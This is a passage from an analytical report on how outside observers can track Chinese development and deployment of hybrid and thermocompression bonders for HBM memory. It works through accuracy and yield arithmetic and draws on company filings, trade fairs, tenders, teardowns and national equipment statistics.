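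The first thing to check is the type of bond, since HBM makers need machines that place single dies (die-to-wafer bonding). Wafer-to-wafer bonding serves flash memory and ordinary DRAM, according to Laser Focus World's *EV Group Highlights Hybrid Bonding, Layer Transfer and Maskless Lithography Technologies* (2026). CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is reportedly testing wafer-to-wafer bonding in Hefei for a new kind of ordinary DRAM, according to 世界新聞網's *傳長鑫存儲研發顛覆性新DRAM 可用DUV生產高密度記憶體*. An order from CXMT for a hybrid bonder might therefore be unrelated to HBM.

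Accuracy is the distance by which a die may miss its target. It matters in relation to the pitch, the distance between the centres of neighbouring copper pads. Suppose that the pads are round and half as wide as the pitch, and that *x* is the placement error divided by the pad's width. The share of each pad that touches its partner is then

(2 ÷ π) × (arccos *x* − *x* × √(1 − *x*²)).

The table applies this formula to an error of 100 nanometres.

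| Pitch | Pad width | Share of pad in contact |
|---|---|---|
| 10 micrometres | 5 micrometres | 97% |
| 5 micrometres | 2.5 micrometres | 95% |
| 2 micrometres | 1 micrometre | 87% |
| 1 micrometre | 0.5 micrometres | 75% |

HBM4 has a pitch of 10 micrometres, according to Tom's Hardware. *The Quest for 3D Hybrid Bonding* (Vardaman, 2025) reproduces a roadmap from the Belgian research centre imec in which the pitch for die-to-wafer bonding shrinks from about 10 micrometres to 5 and then 2. At HBM4's pitch, an error of 500 nanometres would still leave 87 percent of each pad in contact. Chipmakers want a wide safety margin, but a bonder could be several times less accurate than the best machines and still line up HBM pads. The accuracy figure advertised at a trade fair is therefore a weak test of whether a machine can stack memory.

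Placement accuracy figures are easy to misread. Chip Scale Review (2023) reported an accuracy of 160 nanometres "@ ±3s for worst corner", then among the best results for placing single dies. The "3s" means three standard deviations, a range that contains about 99.7 percent of placements if the errors are normally distributed. A company that quoted one standard deviation could advertise the same machine at about 53 nanometres, but nearly a third of its dies would miss by more than that. The corner matters because dies can land slightly rotated. Rotating a die 10 millimetres square by 10 millionths of a radian moves its corners by about 70 nanometres but does not move its centre.

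Yield depends more on cleanliness, since a single particle smaller than a micrometre can hold two surfaces apart across many pads. Small losses also multiply in a tall stack. If 97 percent of placements succeed, 0.97¹² or about 69 percent of twelve-die stacks are good, close to SK hynix's reported HBM3E yield. If 89 percent succeed, about 25 percent of stacks are good, roughly CXMT's reported yield. These figures assume that every loss comes from stacking, but a monitor could still learn a lot from the success rate per placement, which toolmakers rarely advertise.

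Estimating a plant's capacity requires knowing how fast its bonders work. Applied Materials and Besi quote about 1,600 placements an hour for their joint Kinex system. To make a million good twelve-die stacks a year, a plant with a 70 percent yield and machines that run 80 percent of the time would need about 17.1 million placements. A machine at Kinex's speed makes 11.2 million a year, so two would be enough. At 400 an hour, a hypothetical speed for an immature tool, the plant would need seven. A monitor who knew that a plant had five bonders, but not their speed, could not tell whether it fell short of that target or far exceeded it. SUSS's description uses the phrase "maximized throughput", which does not give a speed.

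Customer names are the rarest detail, though companies elsewhere sometimes reveal them in order announcements. When Hanmi sold bonders to SK hynix in June 2026, its filing gave the buyer, the value and the early September delivery deadline, and industry watchers told The Korea Herald which factory would receive them. ASMPT disclosed less in July, when it announced orders for more than 50 thermocompression tools of a type that attaches processors to the boards beneath them and does not stack memory. Evertiq's *ASMPT secures orders for more than 50 chip-to-substrate bonding tools* (2026) identifies the buyers only as packaging contractors.

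### Naura's Qomola HPD30

Naura showed a die-to-wafer hybrid bonder, the Qomola HPD30, at SEMICON China on 25 March 2026. It handles 12-inch wafers, the size used for advanced memory. According to TrendForce's *Naura Reportedly Unveils Hybrid Bonding Tool at SEMICON China* (2026), which draws on STAR Market Daily, Naura is among the first Chinese companies to complete a customer's process verification for this type of machine. The article does not include the machine's accuracy or speed, or the customer's name.

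By the time the public first saw the machine, it had already passed the fourth of the six stages in a toolmaking program. A monitor watching for the start of the customer's trial would have learned of it only after the trial had ended.

Earlier coverage of Naura gave little sign that it was developing a bonder. In spring 2025 the company launched a machine that fills through-silicon vias with copper, and Laoyaoba listed the packaging steps its tools then covered, from etching to cleaning, but not bonding. In January 2026, *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) described Naura's etching, deposition and cleaning tools for HBM, but no bonder. By then the HPD30 bonder was probably in trials at a customer's plant or had just finished them.

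Naura added in its half-year report that its hybrid bonders had completed customer verification in the first half of 2026 and won orders. If the report and the announcement at the fair refer to the same trial, the customer accepted the machine between 1 January and 25 March. The orders came by 30 June, and the public learned of them in late August.

The delay could easily have left no warning before delivery. Hanmi had about three months, until early September, to deliver on an order it received in June. If Naura had received an order in April and delivered as quickly, its machines would have reached the customer in July, before the half-year report came out. Naura is new to bonders and may be slower, but public records don't show whether it is.

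Yicai Global reports that the HPD30 "obtained mass orders", but the Chinese phrase quoted by 张 is 批量订单, literally "batch orders", which could mean five machines or fifty. In 张's account, the sentence covers both Naura's wafer-to-wafer and die-to-wafer bonders, so the orders may have been for wafer-to-wafer machines, which are less useful for HBM. Neither version gives the buyer or the number of machines. Half-year reports in China also usually don't need an audit.

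Naura's revenue also does not show whether it has sold the HPD30 bonder. Naura's summary of its half-year report gives revenue of 20.16 billion yuan and does not mention the bonder. Ten sales at an assumed 20 million yuan each would have brought in 200 million yuan, or 1 percent of the total. Naura's purchase of Nuohe Jianwei in October suggests that it did not consider its work finished with the HPD30.

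### SiCarrier's absence and return

SiCarrier, a Shenzhen toolmaker, drew great attention at SEMICON China in 2025 with machines named after well-known mountains. A year later it had no stand under its own name, which TrendForce called unexpected. Two subsidiaries, Long Sight and Qiyunfang, attended instead, and Qiyunfang promoted chip-design software.

On 14 October 2026 SiCarrier was back under its own name at a fair in Shenzhen, with machines for diffusion, thin films, inspection and measurement. Its staff said they had no new products or technologies to announce, according to etnet's *《大灣區》灣芯展深圳開幕，新凱來展品覆蓋半導體製造多個關鍵環節* (2026). Neither its earlier absence nor its return shows whether its development work had slowed, though an observer might have taken the absence for a setback or a decision to work in secret. None of the coverage mentions a bonder.

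SiCarrier may be able to skip trade fairs partly because of its ownership. Shenzhen's state asset regulator owns all of the company, which was founded in June 2022 and has registered capital of 1.5 billion yuan. Unlike Piotech and Naura, SiCarrier has no public shareholders to impress. Monitors will therefore probably learn more from exhibits about listed toolmakers than about wholly state-owned ones. However, a government that wanted to keep a bonder secret would probably give the job to a company it owned outright.

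People at the Shenzhen stand said certain measuring machines cost tens of millions of yuan each and optical inspection machines cost hundreds of millions. With a bonder's price, a monitor could likewise estimate the number of machines in an order from its total value.

### Chinese bonders on offer

Thermocompression bonders stack the HBM now in production, but Chinese toolmakers have received much more publicity for hybrid bonders. The best-documented domestic thermocompression machine is PrecisioNext's Loong series. In May 2025 it was the country's only contender and still unproven, according to an EE Times China report relayed by TrendForce. No public report since then appears to show a memory maker accepting the Loong or ordering more. This could mean that a trial failed, that a trial is still under way, or that both sides kept a sale private.

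iSABers also sells thermocompression bonders, as its fundraising in 2026 showed, so the Loong is no longer the only known contender. The remaining names come from press and brokers' reports of varying quality.

| Maker | Machine | Latest public status | Origin of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrecisioNext | Thermocompression bonder | Unproven in mass production | EE Times China, May 2025 |
| iSABers | Thermocompression and hybrid bonders | On sale | Coverage of its fundraising, 2026 |
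| Naura | Hybrid bonders | Customer verification complete, batch orders | Naura, March and August 2026 |
| Piotech | Hybrid bonders | Related products in large-scale production | Piotech's chairman, September 2026 |
| Maxwell | Hybrid bonder | Delivered, on trial | Broker's note quoted in October 2026 |
| Baiao Chemical | Hybrid bonder | Delivered, on trial | Broker's note quoted in October 2026 |
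| U-Precision | Unclear | Unclear | South Korean press, January 2026 |

Maxwell seems to have made progress during 2026, but the dates are uncertain. In January Tom's Hardware, citing the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz, reported that the company had developed a hybrid bonder for joining DRAM dies into HBM stacks, and found no indication of how ready it was for mass production. In October 张 cited the broker 东兴证券 for the claim that Maxwell had delivered machines and customers were testing them. 东兴证券 (2026) published a report on hybrid bonding in January. If 张 was citing that report, both accounts describe the same month and are not evidence of progress.

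U-Precision is on the list only because Chosun Biz named it as a maker of HBM packaging equipment. Tom's Hardware could not establish what the company offers or whether it sells anything for HBM commercially. A monitor counting names would find seven Chinese bonder makers, but only two, PrecisioNext and iSABers, have a publicly known machine of the type that HBM plants use today.

The boldest claim came from Piotech's chairman, Lü Guangquan, who told an industry conference in September 2026 that hybrid-bonding products were already in large-scale production. 中金在线's *拓荆科技吕光泉：Hybrid Bonding相关产品已在大规模量产 推进三维IC装备中心建设* (2026) gives the wording as "related products" (相关产品), which could include the surface-preparation and measuring machines that Piotech's subsidiary sells alongside bonders. The subsidiary had almost no revenue in the first half of 2025, but it could have reached large-scale production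 within about a year if customers accepted several machines at once. Its later accounts should show whether they did.

### Early launches, old prototypes and borrowed machines

Toolmakers outside China show how loosely a launch is tied to a machine's progress.

| Machine | Public launch or exhibit | Customer stage |
|---|---|---|
| Hanmi's hybrid bonder for HBM | Launched in 2020 | Use in mass production planned for 2029–2030 |
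| Hanwha Semitech's second hybrid bonder | Plans shown in Taipei, September 2025 | Customer tests due in the first half of 2026 |
| Naura's HPD30 | Shown in Shanghai, March 2026 | Verification already complete, by Naura's account |

According to dates from ZDNet Korea, nine or ten years passed between Hanmi's launch and production. The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Semitek to Launch 'Hybrid Bonder' Early Next Year* (2025) reports that Hanwha Semitech described its plans at a fair several months before customers were due to test the machine. The company had supplied an earlier hybrid bonder to customers in January 2022, and four years later it was still promising a mass-production model "in the near future", according to The Korea Herald's *Hanwha Semitech unveils 2nd-generation hybrid bonder* (2026). Delivery to a customer, the status reported for Maxwell, can therefore come years before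 regular use.

A company can also show the same prototype year after year. Comparing model numbers and specifications across fairs would reveal this, but only if the company publishes specifications. Naura's next showing of the HPD30 could be informative if the company gives the machine's speed or names a customer.

Statements by staff at a trade fair are weaker evidence than company filings. At the 2026 fair, employees of Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment told City News Service that its lithography systems had entered mass production, with "double-digit" annual sales growth, which could mean an increase from ten machines to eleven. False statements in a listed company's reports can bring penalties, so a claim that also appears there deserves more weight than one made only at a fair.

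Outsiders cannot test a claim that a customer has verified a tool, although the measurements that would settle it probably exist. EV Group, an Austrian toolmaker, sells a machine that measures the placement of every die on a bonded wafer, including dies for HBM, according to Semiconductor Digest's *EV Group Achieves Breakthrough in Hybrid Bonding Overlay Control for Chiplet Integration*. A chipmaker that tried a domestic bonder would have such measurements but no reason to publish them. An inspector with access to them could compare the bonder's real accuracy with the advertised accuracy.

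The brand on a trade-fair stand does not always show who developed the equipment. At SEMICON China in 2025, the Chinese brand Aoxinming presented a range of equipment for advanced packaging, including hybrid bonding. According to Laoyaoba (2025), Aoxinming operates independently in China with ASMPT's backing, and the packaging range was ASMPT's own. Aoxinming also showed Machine Pro, a die bonder it had developed itself at a research centre in Shanghai. Treating the whole stand as Chinese would wrongly credit China with ASMPT's hybrid bonders, while dismissing it as foreign would miss a locally developed machine. That machine would not appear in import figures if Aoxinming also builds it in China.

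## Deliveries to memory fabs and packaging plants

A toolmaker chooses what to announce about a new machine, but it has little control over the records a customer leaves when buying one. Before the machine arrives, the customer may have to obtain land and permits for a plant, advertise for bids and pay a deposit.

| Trace | Event behind it | Stage of the toolmaking program | When outsiders can see it |
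|---|---|---|---|
| Land contract or permit | A company plans a plant | None by itself | Up to two years before production |
| Satellite image | Builders finish the shell | None by itself | Within days |
| Tender notice | A plant wants a type of machine | None by itself | Months before delivery |
| Award notice | The plant chooses a supplier | Customer verification or repeat orders | Usually before delivery |
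| Customer deposits | The toolmaker receives orders | Usually repeat orders | Two to four months after the accounting period ends |
| Machines shipped but not accepted | Customers are trying them | Customer verification | Two to four months after the accounting period ends |
| Teardown of a chip on sale | The plant is selling its output | Installed capacity | Months or years after production starts |

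### Land contracts, permits and satellite images

Documents on a local government website revealed China's best-documented HBM packaging project. In June 2024 a Shanghai subsidiary of Innotron, CXMT's parent company, signed a contract for land in the city. Bloomberg's *Parent of China's CXMT to Invest $2.4 Billion in New Chip Plant* (2024) cited the documents in reporting that the plant would cost at least 17.1 billion yuan, package 30,000 units a month and start production in mid-2026. One document listed through-silicon vias among the plant's processes, which suggested stacked memory.

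The start date has since slipped. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware listed the plant as still under construction and due by the end of the year, so the documents gave about two and a half years' notice. But they describe a building, which its owner could equip with South Korean bonders as easily as Chinese ones. They mainly help a monitor know where and when to look for bonders.

Listed companies sometimes publicise new plants themselves, and they have little reason to keep them quiet when investors welcome the news. JCET, China's largest chip packaging firm, announced in June 2026 that it would spend 7.8 billion yuan on a new packaging plant in Shanghai. Its shares rose by the daily limit, according to Yicai's *China's Biggest Chip Packaging Firm JCET Soars on USD1.2 Billion Expansion* (2026).

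Environmental reviews could be more specific. A company planning a chip plant in China has to assess the plant's environmental impact, and local authorities commonly publish the assessment. It usually lists the main equipment, because reviewers need to know what will use chemicals, water and power. A bonder uses little of these, so the company may list it under a general heading such as "packaging equipment", and it can ask the authority to withhold trade secrets. But a published list with a line for bonders would give the number of machines directly. The press does not seem to have reported such a list for the Shanghai plant.

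A monitor can check a permit's timetable against satellite images, which show when builders clear the ground, close the roof and install cooling equipment. The monitor can then distinguish a plant that is six months late from one that nobody started, but can't see what is on the clean-room floor.

### Tenders and award notices

Chinese chip plants have often bought equipment by public tender. The plant posts a notice describing the machine it wants, suppliers bid, and a later notice names the winner. Stockbrokers counted these notices to forecast toolmakers' sales. *半导体设备招投标周资讯* (杨 and 陶, 2021), published in December 2021, gives a weekly count from a Chinese international bidding site. YMTC had posted no new tenders or awards for process equipment that week, while Hua Hong's plant in Wuxi had posted 175 tenders in three weeks.

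Another broker's count, *积塔/华虹招标 53/49台，芯源微/北方华创/拓荆科技中标 15/14/11台* (2022), broke down the tenders of May 2022 by type of machine. The DRAM maker Fujian Jinhua sought nine machines, none for packaging, and Hua Hong sought 49, including three for packaging. Those three could have been bonders, saws or moulding presses, so a monitor would have to read each tender notice to identify them.

Award notices are much more useful. When Fudan University bought a machine for growing silicon-germanium layers in December 2022, the award notice named the buyer, the machine, the Chinese supplier and the supplier's address. A similar notice from CXMT for a domestic thermocompression bonder would link a particular machine to CXMT. A second notice some months later would be evidence of a repeat order, and it could appear before the machines arrived. If delivery took as long as it did for SK hynix's June order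 from Hanmi, a promptly published notice would give about three months' warning.

Public contracts have already drawn attention to another kind of Chinese-made tool, a lithography machine. According to TrendForce, China's science ministry said in late 2025 that it would put about 110 million yuan into a contract for one from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment. Because the money comes from a ministry, the contract is weaker evidence of a working tool than an order that a chipmaker paid for itself.

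It is unclear whether Chinese memory makers still publish their tenders. Both brokers' counts are more than four years old, and the second covered only published data even then. Under the reported 50 percent rule, officials accepted tenders as proof of domestic purchases, which suggests that plants were still preparing them in 2025, but a plant can show a tender to an official without posting it online. Commercial memory makers probably have more choice about publication than a university spending public money, and they have a reason to stop, because a notice that names a foreign supplier could get that supplier in trouble with its own government.

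A monitor should therefore give little weight to a lack of bonder tenders. Even in 2021, a week without notices from YMTC was normal, and only months without any would have suggested that the company had stopped publishing them.

### Deposits and backlogs in toolmakers' accounts

One sale can affect a toolmaker's accounts at order, shipment and acceptance. Customers commonly pay part of the price when they order, and the toolmaker records this deposit as a contract liability, an obligation to deliver the machine. After shipment, the machine usually stays in the toolmaker's inventory as "goods dispatched" until the customer accepts it. The toolmaker books the revenue only upon acceptance.

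If a company's dispatched goods rise while its revenue stays flat, customers are probably still testing its machines. The dispatched-goods figure would have helped to explain Piotech Jianke's quarter without revenue, but listed companies report both figures for the whole group, combining bonders with every other product.

Companies also discuss their backlog, the orders they have accepted but not yet delivered. TrendForce relayed a report that Naura's backlog filled its schedule through the first quarter of 2027. A long backlog may give a monitor more time, because a bonder ordered today might not ship for months. But Naura mostly sells other equipment and could fill an urgent bonder order first. Its backlog would have been about the same without the bonder orders it announced in August.

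Bonders are too cheap to stand out in such totals. Hanmi's thermocompression bonders cost an estimated 3 billion won each, or about 13 million yuan. SK hynix's June order for about 15 of them was worth 7.7 percent of Hanmi's 2025 revenue, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places 44.2bn Won TC Bonder Order with Hanmi* (2026), so it was easy to see in the accounts of a specialist supplier like Hanmi.

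Ten bonders at that price would bring in 130 million yuan, which would be hard to notice among Naura's other sales but would have more than doubled Piotech Jianke's 2024 revenue. Deliveries are therefore easier to detect in a small specialist's accounts than in a large group's, provided that the specialist or its parent is listed.

The buyer's accounts are even less useful, because a purchase of bonders would be too small to stand out in them. CXMT had revenue of 269 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, and ten bonders would cost about as much as it takes in over three hours.

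### Teardowns

A teardown firm can measure a chip without anyone's cooperation by buying one, cutting it open and examining its layers under a microscope. TechInsights, for example, measured the smallest active half-pitch (half the spacing between neighbouring cell structures) in CXMT's fourth-generation DRAM at 14.8 nanometres.

These measurements come late. When TechInsights gave Tom's Hardware that figure, it had not yet analysed CXMT's fifth generation, for which CXMT claimed 11.95 nanometres. CXMT said a sixth-generation product had already passed engineering tests.

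It is harder to tell which machines made a chip, because they leave no label on it. According to a 2024 account that drew on Bloomberg and TechInsights, YMTC had been using tools from AMEC, Naura and Piotech for more of its production steps while still relying on ASML and Lam Research for key machines. TechNode's *YMTC advances homegrown chipmaking technology* (2024) adds that the latest flash chips made with Chinese equipment had more defects and lower yields. A microscope can find the defects, but linking them to a supplier normally requires information from people who know the factory.

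A cross-section of an HBM stack would show how many dies it contains, how far apart the microbumps are and what fills the gaps. The filling would help to settle whether CXMT uses mass reflow with molded underfill, in which the manufacturer heats the full stack together, or the process that puts a film between dies. Chen and Li report in *CXMT adopts SK Hynix's MR-MUF tech to close China's HBM gap* that the company planned to use mass reflow for HBM3, but Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) call the choice of process debatable in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*. The process affects how many bonders a plant needs, because in mass reflow a bonder only has to tack each die in place and can move on to the next one sooner.

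No published teardown of Chinese-made HBM appears to exist. Huawei's Atlas 350, mentioned earlier, would be an obvious candidate, but memory on a Chinese card does not necessarily come from a Chinese plant. Wang and colleagues describe intermediaries who ship partly assembled modules into China, where other firms recover the HBM and mount it beside domestic processors. DRAM makers usually mark their dies, so a teardown could probably identify the memory's manufacturer, but it would be much less likely to identify the maker of the bonder.

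### The state of Chinese HBM in late 2026

CXMT is the Chinese company closest to making modern HBM. In October 2026 two people familiar with its plans told Reuters that it had sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers (*China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*). One of the two sources expected limited production within two months. The company is in risk production, an early run before it has fully qualified the process, with yields of 20 to 30 percent. It has sent out two versions, one with changes meant to raise the yield. In tests the memory performed more like SK hynix's HBM3 than SK hynix's HBM3E.

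CXMT is going ahead with HBM3E production despite low yields because its customers are short of memory. They can get foreign HBM through unofficial channels, but only at several times the normal price, so they will accept a poor domestic supplier. CXMT's output is therefore weaker evidence of good tools, since a plant in a less desperate market would not start production at such yields. The customers include Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and Cambricon, which were evaluating the memory and could use it in products from 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

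Reports of Chinese HBM production have been premature before. *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* (Tom's Hardware, August 2024) relayed a DigiTimes story, with a warning that it might not be accurate. More than two years later, Tom's Hardware knew of no Chinese company making HBM in volume. The DigiTimes story may have been wrong, or "mass production" may have meant a small run.

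The other candidates have even less to show.

| Company | Reported HBM work | What remains unconfirmed or undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT | HBM3E in risk production; Shanghai packaging plant due by the end of 2026 | Its prospectus lists no HBM project |
| XMC | A line for 3,000 wafers a month, under construction since February 2024 | Any production |
| Tongfu | HBM2 samples, with CXMT | Its filings mention only DRAM and flash packaging |
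| Huawei | HBM of its own design, on sale in its cards | The maker of the memory |

XMC, a foundry in Wuhan that left YMTC's control in July 2026, is also developing its own process for through-silicon vias. Its progress is not public, according to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50 percent domestic tooling threshold*.

CXMT could be Huawei's HBM supplier. It has sent Huawei samples of HBM3, and Wang and colleagues expect the two companies to use custom HBM that departs from the JEDEC standards. Two other Chinese DRAM firms have ties to Huawei, but neither appears to make HBM. Fujian Jinhua sells Huawei about 90 percent of its custom DDR4, an older type of ordinary memory. Huawei reportedly backs SwaySure, but the analyst Jim Handy doubts that SwaySure's planned production line could make HBM.

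None of these accounts identifies the bonders in use. CXMT's yields don't help, because they combine losses in making the DRAM with losses in stacking it. Wang and colleagues separate the two in a model of CXMT's eight-die HBM3, in which 35 percent of the DRAM dies are good and 70 percent of the stacks survive packaging:

0.35 × 0.70 ≈ 0.25.

In that model, most of the loss occurs before the dies reach a bonder. A 70 percent yield for eight dies implies that about 96 percent of placements succeed, if the losses all come from placement. These figures are modelled, not measured, and they are hard to square with the same article's judgment that stacking is the main obstacle for CXMT's HBM. The article also calls packaging the more manageable problem, because export controls restrict it less. Tom's Hardware was more pessimistic in January, saying that back-end work could limit China's HBM supply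 even if the DRAM dies were good enough. If Wang and colleagues' numbers are about right, a Chinese bonder could be working well in a plant with a poor overall yield.

### Companies that leave HBM out of their filings

CXMT listed its shares in Shanghai in July 2026. Wang and colleagues found that its prospectus, the fullest account of the company available to outsiders until then, does not mention HBM. CXMT planned to raise 29.5 billion yuan, 20.5 billion of it to upgrade production lines and DRAM technology and 9 billion for research.

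Shanghai land documents published two years before CXMT's prospectus were evidence that the company had an HBM program, though a monitor who relied on the prospectus might have concluded that it had none. The two records are compatible, because a company has to explain in its prospectus how it will spend the money it is raising, and the packaging plant could have other funding. The chip designer GigaDevice disclosed in early 2024 that Innotron had arranged to raise 10.8 billion yuan from investors, including GigaDevice itself.

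HBM was also a very small part of CXMT's business. Ordinary DRAM brought in about 99 percent of its revenue in 2025, and Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT used about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of that year. They expect that number to reach nearly 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 55,000 a year later, so the next annual reports will be a better test. If HBM grows that much and CXMT still leaves it out of its reports, the most likely explanation will be caution about sanctions.

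Tongfu has worked closely with CXMT for some time, according to Wang and colleagues, yet its filings mention only DRAM and flash packaging. Revenue from a batch of HBM samples would be too small to be listed separately, and both firms have reason to avoid the attention of American officials. Tongfu could publish the same filings with or without a secret HBM line, so the omission barely changes the odds that it has one.

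### How many bonders a plant needs

The formula for hourly output given at the start becomes a monthly one with two small changes:

stacks per month = bonders × bonds per hour × running hours × yield ÷ dies per stack.

"Yield" here means the share of stacks that survive packaging, because the plant tests its dies first and stacks only good ones. Speed is the least certain input. Makers of HBM thermocompression bonders don't seem to publish it, so the example uses the 1,600 placements an hour that Applied Materials and Besi quote for a hybrid bonder as a high case, with two slower assumed speeds below it. It has these inputs:

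- 10 bonders, an arbitrary number
- 600 running hours a month, an assumption that leaves about 18 percent of the time for maintenance and faults
- a packaging yield of 70 percent, from Wang and colleagues' model of CXMT's eight-die HBM3
- 8 dies per stack, the smaller of the two heights that HBM3E allows
- 8 stacks per processor, an assumption

At 400 bonds an hour, the calculation is

10 × 400 × 600 × 0.70 ÷ 8 = 210,000 stacks a month.

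| Bonds per hour | Basis | Stacks per month from 10 bonders | Processors supplied per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Assumed, very slow | 52,500 | about 6,600 |
| 400 | Assumed | 210,000 | about 26,000 |
| 1,600 | Quoted for a hybrid bonder | 840,000 | 105,000 |

Ten machines at the middle speed could therefore stack the memory for about 315,000 processors a year. With taller stacks of twelve dies and the same success rate per placement, the packaging yield would fall to about 59 percent and monthly output to about 117,000 stacks.

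The same arithmetic gives the number of bonders CXMT could use. If each wafer has room for 500 HBM dies and 35 percent of them are good, the 30,000 HBM wafers a month that Wang and colleagues forecast for the end of 2026 would yield 5.25 million good dies. A bonder that places 400 dies an hour places 240,000 a month, so 22 machines could stack all the good dies. CXMT would need 88 machines at 100 dies an hour, and six at 1,600.

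Twenty-two bonders at Hanmi's price would cost about 290 million yuan, or 1.7 percent of the announced investment in the Shanghai plant. SK hynix bought about two-thirds as many in a single order. A domestic toolmaker could supply them without a large factory, and a monitor who overlooked one medium-sized order could miss most of a country's HBM capacity. Plants would buy more than this minimum because they need spares and rarely keep every machine busy.

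The calculation also helps interpret the plant's advertised capacity of "30,000 units per month", which Bloomberg did not define. If a unit is a finished stack, two bonders at the middle speed could do all the bonding, and the plant would supply fewer than 4,000 processors a month, which is very little for 17.1 billion yuan. If a unit is a wafer, the plant would need about 22 bonders at CXMT's modelled DRAM yield. It would need 54 at the 85 percent yield that Wang and colleagues treat as the low end of a mature process, because more dies would be worth stacking. The wafer reading also matches their separate forecast for CXMT's HBM wafers, though they may have used the same documents. If units are wafers, a monitor who took them to be stacks would underestimate the plant's capacity at least fifteenfold.

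### National figures for domestic equipment

Several organisations estimate how much of China's chipmaking equipment comes from Chinese firms, and their figures for 2025 range from 21 to 35 percent.

| Count | 2024 | 2025 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | 16% | 21% | Equipment for processing wafers |
| Yole Group | not given | 23.2% | Semiconductor equipment |
| China Semiconductor Industry Association | 25% | 35% | Semiconductor equipment |

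The Bernstein figures come from Lin and Rasgon's *China Semicap* (2026). Yole Group, in *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* (2026), puts the share at 8 percent in 2021 and expects 39 percent by 2030. Van Gerven, in *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (2026), traces the highest figure to the industry association.

Writers also disagree about what the 35 percent measures. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* treats it as a share of the market, meaning current sales, and warns that comprehensive data on the pace of localization are not available. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*, citing DigiTimes, treats it as a share of the equipment in use at Chinese fabs. The second reading is hard to believe. Suppose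 that the fabs' stock of equipment grew by 20 percent in 2025. For the domestic share of that stock to rise from 25 to 35 percent in one year, Chinese firms would have had to supply

(0.35 × 1.2 − 0.25) ÷ 0.2 = 85 percent

of the new machines. China imported $51.1 billion of chipmaking equipment that year, so domestic sales would have been about $290 billion. Naura, one of the largest Chinese toolmakers, took in about $3 billion in the first half of 2026.

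Estimates for single types of tool vary just as much. The industry association puts the domestic share of lithography at 18 percent and of thin-film deposition above 40 percent. The trade site Ijiwei gives less than 5 percent for lithography and 20 to 30 percent for deposition, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs*. The estimates may differ because some cover only older production lines, or because some count machines while others measure their value.

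According to Yole, Chinese firms are replacing foreign tools fastest in etching, deposition, polishing and thinning. Neither Yole's published summary nor van Gerven's article gives a share for bonders. CSET counts advanced packaging separately, but the pronounced Chinese gains it found there were in the same classes of equipment that had driven growth in wafer processing. A packaging plant also etches, plates and cleans, so the domestic share of its equipment can rise while all its bonders are still foreign.

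More than half of the equipment in one new memory fab may be Chinese, compared with a typical 15 to 30 percent elsewhere, according to TrendForce's *China Memory Expansion Lifts Domestic Equipment Suppliers* (2026). The fab makes wafers, so this share doesn't measure packaging equipment. Its "vertical stacking" tools build up layers of flash memory within a die rather than stacking finished dies. The article also lists Kingsemi beside Piotech as a supplier of bonding equipment for packaging. However, Kingsemi's "bonding" machines may be ones that temporarily attach a wafer to a carrier while another tool thins it, so the article alone is not enough evidence to count Kingsemi as an HBM bonder maker.

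Even a perfect national count would barely show the change a monitor is looking for. If Yole's share applied to a market with $51.1 billion of imports, China's total spending on equipment would have been about $67 billion. Replacing 22 foreign bonders with Chinese ones, at $1.9 million each, would raise the domestic share by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

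## What remains visible when a state conceals the program

Nearly every sign described so far came from a company that benefited from disclosing it. Piotech needed its shareholders' approval, Naura wanted customers, and CXMT's parent needed land for a plant. A government that wanted to keep monitors from counting its bonders might order such companies to stop publishing. Some of that silence would do the government almost no harm, but the rest would slow the program or depend on people and companies abroad staying silent too.

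### What silence costs in each channel

| Channel | What a monitor loses | What the silence costs the state |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Filings that name the toolmaker and its owners | Private investors' money, unless the state pays for everything |
| Patents | Details of the machine and the inventors' names | Protection against copying abroad |
| Job advertisements | The skills and places a company is recruiting for | Slower hiring, mostly through personal contacts |
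| Chinese customs figures | Monthly imports by product and city | Little, but exporting countries still publish their side |
| Trade fairs | Model names and specifications | Almost nothing if a customer has already committed |
| Tenders | The buyer, the supplier and the date | Competing bids |
| Land and building permits | The purpose and timetable of a plant | Little, but satellites still photograph the site |
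| Chips on sale | Proof that a plant is producing | Commercial sales of the memory |

Evidence from trade fairs and tenders would probably disappear first. A memory maker that has already chosen a domestic bonder can order it by private contract, and the toolmaker loses only the chance to attract other buyers. Investment is almost as easy to hide when a government owns the whole company. Shenzhen's government, for example, owns all of SiCarrier, which had no stand of its own at the 2026 Shanghai fair.

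A listed company would find silence harder. Naura has told investors that customers ordered its hybrid bonders, so analysts would notice if it stopped mentioning them, but they would not know why. In an invented example, a monitor sees a 70 percent chance that a toolmaker will continue its bonder project openly for another year, a 20 percent chance that it will drop the project and a 10 percent chance that the state will make the project secret. The monitor also assumes that an open project has a 10 percent chance of leaving no public trace in a year, while a dropped or secret one has a 90 percent chance. After a silent year, the chance of a secret project has risen from 10 to 26 percent, which is a reason to look harder, but the chance of a dropped one has risen from 20 to 53 percent.

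Foreign records are harder for China to suppress because it does not control South Korean and Japanese export statistics or the order books of foreign parts makers. It can make these records useless only by building the machines and their parts at home.

Finished high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is also hard to hide if it is sold commercially. It is useful only beside a processor, and a teardown firm can buy any processor on open sale and examine the memory inside. To prevent this, the government would have to keep the processors in buildings it controls and leave commercial customers such as Alibaba without them.

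No government can be sure of silencing everyone who works on a project. China's lithography program and Iran's nuclear program both became public because people talked.

### The lithography prototype in Shenzhen

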